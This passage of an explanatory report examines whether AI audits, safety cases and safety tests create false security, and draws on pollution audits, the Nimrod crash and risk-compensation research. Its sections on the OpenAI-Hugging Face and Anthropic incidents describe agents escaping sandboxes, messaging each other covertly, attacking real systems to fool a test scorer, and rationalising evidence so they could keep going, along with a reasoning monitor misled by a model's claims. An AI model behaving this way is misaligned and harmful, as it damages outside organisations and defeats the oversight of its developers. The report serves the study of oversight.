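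| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

For the rechecks, staff from engineering colleges went to the same factory, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The bonus depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched theirs. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the recheck from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the rechecks, so that they could compare different pollutants. They then averaged the results for water and for air, and combined the two:

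score = (water average + air average) ÷ 2

An auditor whose readings matched the rechecks exactly scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the usual system, many of the false readings were just inside the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Low fees help explain the false readings. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who charged 24,000 had probably not taken all the measurements. The reform cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully on the factories in the reformed one. The dishonesty therefore came largely from the way the market worked, and replacing a few bad firms would not have stopped it.

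About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. These factories risked the most from an honest report, because the board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit and could have a factory's electricity cut off. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the board had been unable or unwilling to punish polluters.

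Because the researchers assigned factories at random and measured the pollution itself, this is unusually strong evidence that better audits can reduce harm. It doesn't show which part of the reform mattered most, since the changes were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. Without rechecks, for example, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. The reform also did little about missing audits. Roughly a quarter to a third of the factories submitted no report each year, with no significant difference between the treatment and control groups.

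It is less clear that the old system made people feel safe. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality. For these insiders, the audits were wasteful bureaucracy. A local resident who heard that a factory had passed its audit was more likely to be deceived.

A government could copy the payment arrangements for AI by assigning auditors to developers and paying the auditors from a levy, much as New York State will charge large developers for its oversight office. But it would have fewer auditors to assign. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, while the profession of auditing frontier AI developers barely exists.

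The rechecks would be harder to copy in AI audits. An engineer who takes a second sample from the same chimney gets a direct measurement of the pollution. An evaluator who repeats a test on the same version of an AI model can catch a colleague who skipped the test or invented the result. But if the test doesn't reveal what the model can do, both evaluators will get the same wrong answer, and a bonus for agreement will reward them for it. Rechecks are better suited to facts about the company, such as whether it ran the tests it had promised or restricted access to a model's weights.

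### The Nimrod safety case

People can also produce a misleading safety document without meaning to deceive anyone. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod on a routine mission over Afghanistan caught fire in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official inquiry (*The Nimrod Review*), writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the technical cause was leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

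The Nimrod had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. BAE Systems, a defence company, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The inquiry called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The inquiry concluded that with proper work the loss "would have been avoided", according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

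Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The document made this untested belief look like an engineering result, and the independent adviser did not prevent that.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists faults that the inquiry found in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, not only in the Nimrod's. Many were too long, obscurely written and not focused on the major hazards. The ministry also routinely gave the work to consultants, some of whom might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave described the deeper causes of the accident as organisational and managerial.

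Critics of safety paperwork can fairly cite the Nimrod crash, but the inquiry judged that a good safety case would have saved the crew. The investigators had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew from the fire where to look. A single crash also can't show how often safety cases have prevented accidents.

Anthropic's promise to delay a model when the company is clearly in the lead relies on something like a safety case. The people who write it could easily repeat the Nimrod team's mistake and assume that a sixth model is safe because the last five caused no disaster, although the sixth may be able to do things the others couldn't. The one weak step in the argument can also be easy to miss in a very long document.

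The analogy overstates what care can achieve. Fuel and hot pipes are familiar hazards, and engineers could have found the danger by examining the aircraft. Diligent and honest people could write a safety case for an AI model and still miss the main danger, so to write a good one they would have to state plainly what they could not rule out.

### Who would audit AI developers

Illinois makes the developer responsible for the yearly audits that begin in 2028, so the developer will presumably choose and pay the auditor, as in the usual system in Gujarat. The audits check only whether a company follows its own framework, so, like New York City's, they have no pass mark. Illinois's whistleblower rules give some protection to employees who speak up about an audit they know is wrong. The state could reduce the risk further by assigning the auditors, or by having a second team repeat a fifth of each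 auditor's checks, as Duflo and colleagues did.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, would address the missing pass mark for the largest companies by having licensed organisations judge their frameworks. The companies would still hire their own assessors, but an assessor that was too lenient could lose its licence. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat, but it did little to keep them honest when hardly anyone checked their work. A regulator might also hesitate to revoke a licence if few organisations could do the job. If there were only three, removing one would increase the workload of each of the other two by half.

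Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would give outsiders the access of an employee, so they could see much more than New York's hiring auditors, who usually couldn't examine the software's workings. But the company can still choose and pay its evaluators. Accenture, whose contract with Anthropic is worth $200 million a year, has a strong reason to keep its client happy, although a large consultancy could survive losing such a contract more easily than a small research group could.

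Working closely with a company may also affect an evaluator's judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed, which suggests that incentives can overcome the effect of such ties. But they spent only about three days a year at each factory, while an embedded evaluator might share an office with the company's staff for years.

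Outside reviewers can disagree with the company they review, as METR did over Anthropic's August risk report, but the redactions kept anyone else from checking who was right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve reviewers, which gives someone other than Anthropic's managers a say in who does the work. This power does not give outsiders access to the redacted evidence or provide a second team to check the reviewers' findings.

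*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. It also calls for auditors to have deep access and keep their assessments up to date, and an appendix covers the risks of "auditee pays" arrangements and alternatives to them. Stating an audit's level could reduce false security by making clear how much confidence the audit can support. The outside review in Anthropic's earlier framework, which covered procedure but not outcomes, would presumably have earned a low level, and readers who saw that rating would have been less likely to think the reviewers had judged the models safe.

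But a level can also mislead people who mistake a thorough audit for a safe product. A high level would mean that the auditors had looked hard, even if they had found serious problems or been unable to rule them out. A developer would have an incentive to put the level in its press release and leave the findings in the report. The regulator could require it to publish the two together.

Somebody also has to decide whether an audit meets the standard for its level. Manheim and colleagues would have audit standards boards set the standards, because they think standards written by the industry lack credibility. Such a board would make it harder for an auditor to call a superficial check thorough, but it would not by itself remove the financial pressure. If developers still hired and paid the auditors, and nobody repeated any of the work, an auditor would have much the same reason to be generous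 as the auditors in Gujarat had.

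## What passing safety tests has meant for frontier models

An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised, but still depends on what those tests can reveal. Before releasing a model, frontier developers run capability tests, which measure what it can do, such as breaking into a computer network. They also run alignment tests, which look for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, such as cheating or ignoring limits.

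### What a test can show

If a model breaks into a network during a test, its developer knows that it can, but the developer learns much less if the model fails. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or may not have thought of the situation in which it would succeed.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its runs, the chance that n runs will show the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 150 runs, that gives:

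| How often the model misbehaves | Chance of seeing it in 150 runs |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 78% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 run in 23,500 | 0.6% |

The last row uses a real figure from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. More runs would not necessarily have exposed the danger earlier, since testers could have run a properly sealed version any number of times without seeing a break-in. The six break-ins depended on a mistake in the set-up, and four of them happened in the same exercise.

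The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site. More than a hundred experts prepared the report, with the support of over 30 countries and international organisations. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

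### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety test can also measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure safety or general ability. The researchers combined dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this capability score.

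A correlation near 1 means ranking models by safety score gives almost the same order as ranking them by ability. A correlation near zero means the benchmark measures something other than ability, and a negative one means more capable models score worse. Many of the benchmarks had high correlations, including a well-known test of truthfulness. The correlation was negative on a test of hazardous knowledge, because more capable models know more that could help someone build a weapon.

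A developer can therefore report progress on safety just by training a bigger model. The benchmark still has some value, since users are better off if a more capable model really does tell them fewer falsehoods. But that improvement would have come anyway, so it is weak evidence of the developer's care, and even weaker evidence about dangers that grow with ability.

### Whether companies do what they promised

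Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in companies' safety frameworks. Finding out whether companies keep those promises is harder, because most of the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic publishes an account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, but this is not an independent check. Anthropic last updated this account on 23 July 2026, the day it began the review that uncovered the break-ins.

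METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without their developer's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small operation, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR did not grade the companies or check their promises one by one.

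METR itself listed weaknesses in that assessment. A company could withdraw without anyone announcing it and remove private information about itself from the report. METR mentioned those removals only if it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the risk, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

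Anthropic's own August Risk Report disclosed a serious lapse in its filters against biological weapons, which Karnofsky had counted as a partial success of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The filters were off for a large group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the filters, until April 2026. An outsider checking whether the company had built the filters would have found that it had, and could easily have missed the gap. Although the lapse doesn't show that any contractor wanted a weapon, it shows that a safeguard can work well in tests and still not be running.

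### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They could get software packages only through a service that OpenAI hosted.

To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran these evaluations without the protections its public products have, such as filters that block dangerous hacking requests. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use them here. Safety therefore depended mostly on the sandbox, which OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

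The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

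The test itself was part of the problem. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. The agents already had a way to get correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. METR understands that OpenAI had not built that check, so an agent could have passed by cheating, and a high score would not necessarily have shown skill at hacking.

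OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, which it set out in a technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the package service to communicate. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests two days later.

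The agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed this a day later (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

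OpenAI then shut down the models involved, removed the package service from its research sandboxes and tightened their isolation. It now requires monitors that read the model's reasoning whenever it uses software tools to train or test a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold for a time.

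OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning about the incident, and a known incident is easier to catch than a new one.

METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, but their findings can't settle how well OpenAI handled the warnings. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment beyond free use of its models. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, which is more believable because it reflects badly on the company.

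### Anthropic's test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on 23 July. Within a day, it had found that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems, starting in April. All the break-ins happened during exercises that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. The models had to find information hidden on another machine. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but neither it nor Irregular knew that a set-up mistake had left the internet accessible.

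As at OpenAI, the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions were off, although the models kept their safety training. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and then got into a security company's infrastructure. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It had "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped on its own when it recognised its target was real.

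By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted the models at various points in the records, sometimes after altering the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model may have stopped only by luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns. Anthropic now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and for being willing to cause harm to finish a task.

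Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed the records, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested a model in a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built such tests:

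| | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something severely harmful in a simulated hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to get out of its sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attacked a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, Mythos 5 has the same perfect score as its successors, although it had already attacked real systems, so that row alone would make it look as safe as they are. The other rows distinguish the models better. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5, so these rows also seem to measure something other than general ability, which is what Ren and colleagues wanted from a safety test.

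Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact percentages. The testing program was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The newer models also did severe harm only after correctly stating that the exercise was fake. Nobody knows how far the results apply to real systems.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and added a program that blocks any attempt to leave the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each evaluation, outside testers must now verify that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model what it must not touch.

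Anthropic's results also bear on OpenAI's new safeguard. When Anthropic ran one of its reasoning monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated the model's claims that everything was simulated as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. OpenAI's monitors may be better, and Anthropic's new blocking program caught the behaviour reliably. But a company that relied mainly on reading its models' reasoning could be trusting it too much.

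### Whether this was false security

These incidents prove that safeguards failed, but not that anyone had trusted them too much. A careful company can test a sandbox thoroughly and still have it fail because of a flaw nobody knew about.

That would be a fair defence of OpenAI up to late June, but it is much weaker for July, when the company resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of the package service. Its leaders may have been less careless than this suggests, because those in charge of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Another team had seen signs of it in May. The leaders' confidence may have matched what they had been told, but the evidence OpenAI held did not justify that much confidence, and the company accepts that it should have responded earlier.

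Anthropic had less reason than OpenAI to be confident, because its models didn't have to break out as OpenAI's agents did. They used a connection that was already open, which a check before the tests could have found. Anthropic later admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". In the spring, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it says that effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. US Representative Casar's office argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic started looking for them only after OpenAI's disclosure, which supports this argument.

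It is less clear that the public had been misled about the models. Anthropic had already reported milder versions of both faults, and had described an earlier model, Mythos Preview, searching for users' login details without regard for the harm, so careful readers of its reports had some warning. METR had also called small unauthorised operations plausible. Still, one investigator of the Hugging Face attack published a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so even someone who followed the subject closely could expect less than what happened.

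Anthropic's formal risk ratings are hard to test against outcomes because they have no numbers attached. According to The Next Web, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as very low in February and raised the rating to low in August. Breaking into three organisations is serious but far short of a catastrophe, so the incidents don't show that the February rating was wrong.

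The July statement is a clearer example. Anthropic cited its newest model's restraint as a hopeful sign but warned that three incidents were too few to prove a trend. Later tests suggested that the restraint was partly luck. For about six weeks, anyone reassured by that example had more confidence than the evidence justified. Anthropic attributed this to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, and it published the correction itself.

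### Problems found in time

Tests and monitoring have also caught problems before they reached the public. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to win rewards in training without doing the tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training, fixed the exercises involved and continued from an earlier copy. In April it paused changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults.

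Such cases are probably more common than the public record shows, but they are hard to verify because the company usually decides whether to mention them. Anthropic attributes its released models' better behaviour partly to the spring clean-up, and one experiment gives this some support. A model that Anthropic deliberately trained on faulty exercises attacked simulated companies much more readily than the released models did.

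The tests that went wrong in July also served part of their purpose, though Hugging Face bore some of the harm. OpenAI learned what its internal model could do while the public had no access to it, and strengthened its controls while it was still preparing its next model, Astra. The results also depended heavily on the set-up. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task when they ran with the software and instructions that its customers get. Tests can therefore overstate the danger to customers if they leave out those protections, or understate the danger inside the laboratory if they include them.

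A test can also find a problem that people then explain away. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only the first of which practised on exercises that taught it to accept failure when a task was impossible. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake, and in later experiments, adding more of them substantially reduced the model's habit of explaining away evidence. Repeating the tests until staff could tell a real decline from chance would have delayed the decision but given them better grounds for it.

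## Whether reassurance leads people to take more risk

False security does harm only if someone acts on it. The danger grows if an executive trusts a misleading audit and therefore launches a model sooner, sells it to more customers or drops another safeguard. Her trust adds no danger if she would have launched the same model on the same day with the same protections anyway.

Expected harm depends on how likely a system is to fail and on exposure, meaning how much people use it:

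expected harm = probability of failure × exposure

Suppose a safeguard cuts the probability of failure from 10% to 8% for each unit of use. Without the safeguard, a company that uses 10 units can expect 1 failure. If the safeguard encourages it to use 15 units, it can expect 1.2 failures, which is more than before. The safeguard increases expected failures if use grows by more than 25%, to above 12.5 units, because 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25.

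The worst case is a safeguard that everyone trusts but that barely reduces risk, because a small increase in use is enough to cancel its benefit. A safeguard that halves the probability of harm per use backfires only if use more than doubles, while one that cuts it by 5% backfires once use grows by more than about 5.3%.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. People may do it even when they judge the protection correctly, and it can be sensible, since 15 units of use bring more benefit than 10. With false security, people also overestimate the protection. If the company wrongly believes that the safeguard has cut the probability to 5%, it may double its use to 20 units and expect the same 1.0 failures as before, but it will get 1.6 on average.

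### Evidence from roads, racetracks and medicine

The best-known study of risk compensation is by the economist Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s the US government made seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features mandatory in cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, Peltzman found in 1975 that deaths had not fallen. Robertson (1977), in a critique of the study, explains that Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them. The abstract of Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes the evidence more cautiously, as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

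Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the protection from safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting effect.

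Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had a better test, because US states adopted seat belt laws in different years. They followed every state from 1983 to 1997 and looked at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt can't protect. If belts made drivers careless, more of these people should have died where belt use rose. Cohen and Einav found that belt use had no significant effect on deaths in these groups, while deaths inside cars fell.

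Some earlier studies found more deaths where more people wore seat belts. Cohen and Einav think this was probably because people buckle up when driving is dangerous. When they counted only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had caused, the apparent harm disappeared.

Laboratory evidence they cite suggests that seat belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. Those passengers would have to be in 67% to 100% more such crashes to lose the whole benefit, which would take a drastic change in driving. But pedestrians gain nothing from seat belts, so even a small increase in crashes would leave them worse off.

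*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths inside cars. Most of the paper's estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars. But when populous states were given more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after states moved to this stricter enforcement, so some drivers may have compensated by taking more risk.

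The clearest case of greater risk-taking fully cancelling out a safety gain comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

Evidence from other fields is mixed:

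- In trials of male circumcision to prevent HIV, men took little or no extra sexual risk afterwards, although *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* notes that intensive health education may have helped.
- *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this compensation was at best partial.
- Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had people wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task where a helmet offered no protection.

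The helmet experiment is the most relevant to false security because it suggests that a safeguard can make people feel safer about dangers it doesn't cover. But it measured choices in a laboratory, not accidents.

Apart from Peltzman's disputed result and the racing drivers, the offset in these studies is partial or absent. This counts against the stronger theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep their risk at a fixed level.

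### Why AI developers might behave like racing drivers

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains differences in risk compensation by how much people gain from recklessness. An ordinary driver who speeds saves a few minutes, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. An AI developer may be closer to the racing driver, since a slightly better model can attract customers from rival companies.

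The post uses a simple model of a single AI lab. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and the lab then chooses how capable to make its AI, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the lab's payoff is C + k, where k is how much better its staff consider a world without AI than a catastrophe. The lab chooses C to maximise:

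e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then e^(k/S − 1), which falls as S rises if k is positive. More safety work therefore makes a catastrophe more likely. With k set at 1 for illustration, the results are:

| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Same chance if capability can't exceed 3 |
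|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

With little safety work, the lab builds nothing because the danger isn't worth it. As the work improves, the lab pushes capability up so fast that the danger grows. The last column shows what happens if the lab reaches a point where it can't usefully raise capability any further. From then on, more safety work makes the AI safer. Flying is the post's example. Early improvements caused more crashes by making people willing to fly at all, but once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer.

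The model can also show the effect of false security. Suppose S is 4, but the lab believes twice as much safety work has been done. Without a limit, it chooses a capability of 7 instead of 3, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 47% to 17%. With the limit at 3, the mistake changes nothing, because the lab was already at the maximum the limit allows.

The writer doesn't know how large risk compensation is in AI. The most alarming results come from the strong assumption that the lab's benefit from capability can grow without limit.

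### Competitors who trade safety for performance

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models several companies competing to build a risky technology. Each level of safety limits the performance a company can achieve. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and, if it avoids a disaster, gain more from it.

Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to make AI safer and tell every company about it. A company that kept its system's performance the same would be safer. But it could instead build a more capable system at its old level of risk, or an even riskier one, and it fears that its rivals will do the same. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* says that this competition can completely erase the discovery's benefit.

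The effect of a safety discovery depends on whether companies can still increase performance. If they are already near the highest performance that anyone can afford, they can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so the discovery reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because they are already pushing performance as far as they can. Small improvements are more likely to be wasted on moderately careful companies, which have been limiting performance and can use the extra safety to increase it.

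The conditions under which a discovery raises total risk are much narrower than those under which it is merely wasted. The discovery has to work at every level of performance, and the formula for who wins the race has to take a particular form. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research helps developers build more capable systems than they could before, which would let them take new risks.

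In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a related result for two rival states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Safety improvements may raise the risk at first, but they always lower it once the technology is safe enough. The more hostile the rivals are, the sooner they reach that point, because bitter enemies are willing to deploy dangerous versions anyway.

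These models assume that making a system safer reduces its performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) represents this trade-off with a number, θ. For the same spending on safety, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about θ%. If θ is zero, a company can improve performance without making its system less safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that safer designs can reduce performance, but notes that some design choices might improve both. The models apply less the more common such choices are.

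Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing for a commercial prize to estimate how much of a safety improvement is lost when labs respond by racing faster. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at the start. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs changed nothing else, that chance would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power devoted to making AI more capable from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain.

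Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. In the model, if audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would race harder, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 53.6%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The model treats each lab's safety spending as fixed, so it can't show whether a lab that passed an audit would cut its other safety work.

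People have also played such races in experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to develop AI less safely. However, the game was short and simplified, and the experiment varied only the risk to the players, while a real AI accident could hurt many other people.

### False confidence and the dangerous valley

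*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "false sense of security problem" with alignment work, which aims to make AI act as its developer intends. Such work could lead people who decide whether to deploy AI, or society more broadly, to believe wrongly that the risk of large-scale accidents or misuse is low. They may then neglect precautions they would otherwise have taken.

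This can happen when a system only looks aligned. The paper gives the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. People may also wrongly assume that techniques that work on today's systems will work on more capable ones. Safetywashing makes both mistakes more likely.

Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot without using existing methods to curb its bad behaviour. The chatbot alarmed many people without doing much harm, whereas a better-behaved one might have reassured them about future systems that the same methods couldn't control. This argument applies only to failures that are visible and do little harm, and a developer can't count on either in advance.

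In the "dangerous valley problem", alignment work makes a system "sufficiently safe that the developer is incentivized to deploy it", but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion from a launch and lose $20 billion in a disaster. It will launch if the probability of disaster is below 50%. If society would gain $15 billion from the launch and lose $100 billion in the disaster, the launch benefits society only if that probability is below 15%.

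At a probability of 60%, the developer keeps the system off the market and nobody gets hurt. If alignment work then lowers the probability to 30%, the developer launches, and society faces an expected loss of $30 billion for a benefit of $15 billion. Because expected harm was zero before the launch, launching raises it unless the risk is eliminated entirely. The launch would still be worthwhile if further work brought the probability below 15%.

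A developer can enter the valley with an accurate estimate of the risk, so better information alone won't keep it out. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a launch. They recommend countering false security with outside audits, clearer statements of what a technique can't do, and the ability to withdraw a system after release. Audits help only if they are reliable, and many in New York and Gujarat were not. Guest and colleagues are confident that precautions like these can keep alignment work very beneficial overall.

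### What labels do to trust

Experiments with AI labels test part of the argument by checking whether reassurance changes what people think and do. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) showed 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but did not significantly change how people judged specific situations.

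Warnings also seem to affect opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered its users. Those who saw a label warning them about the flattery trusted the chatbot slightly less and were a little less inclined to use it again, but the warning had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. A label that only disclosed that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference.

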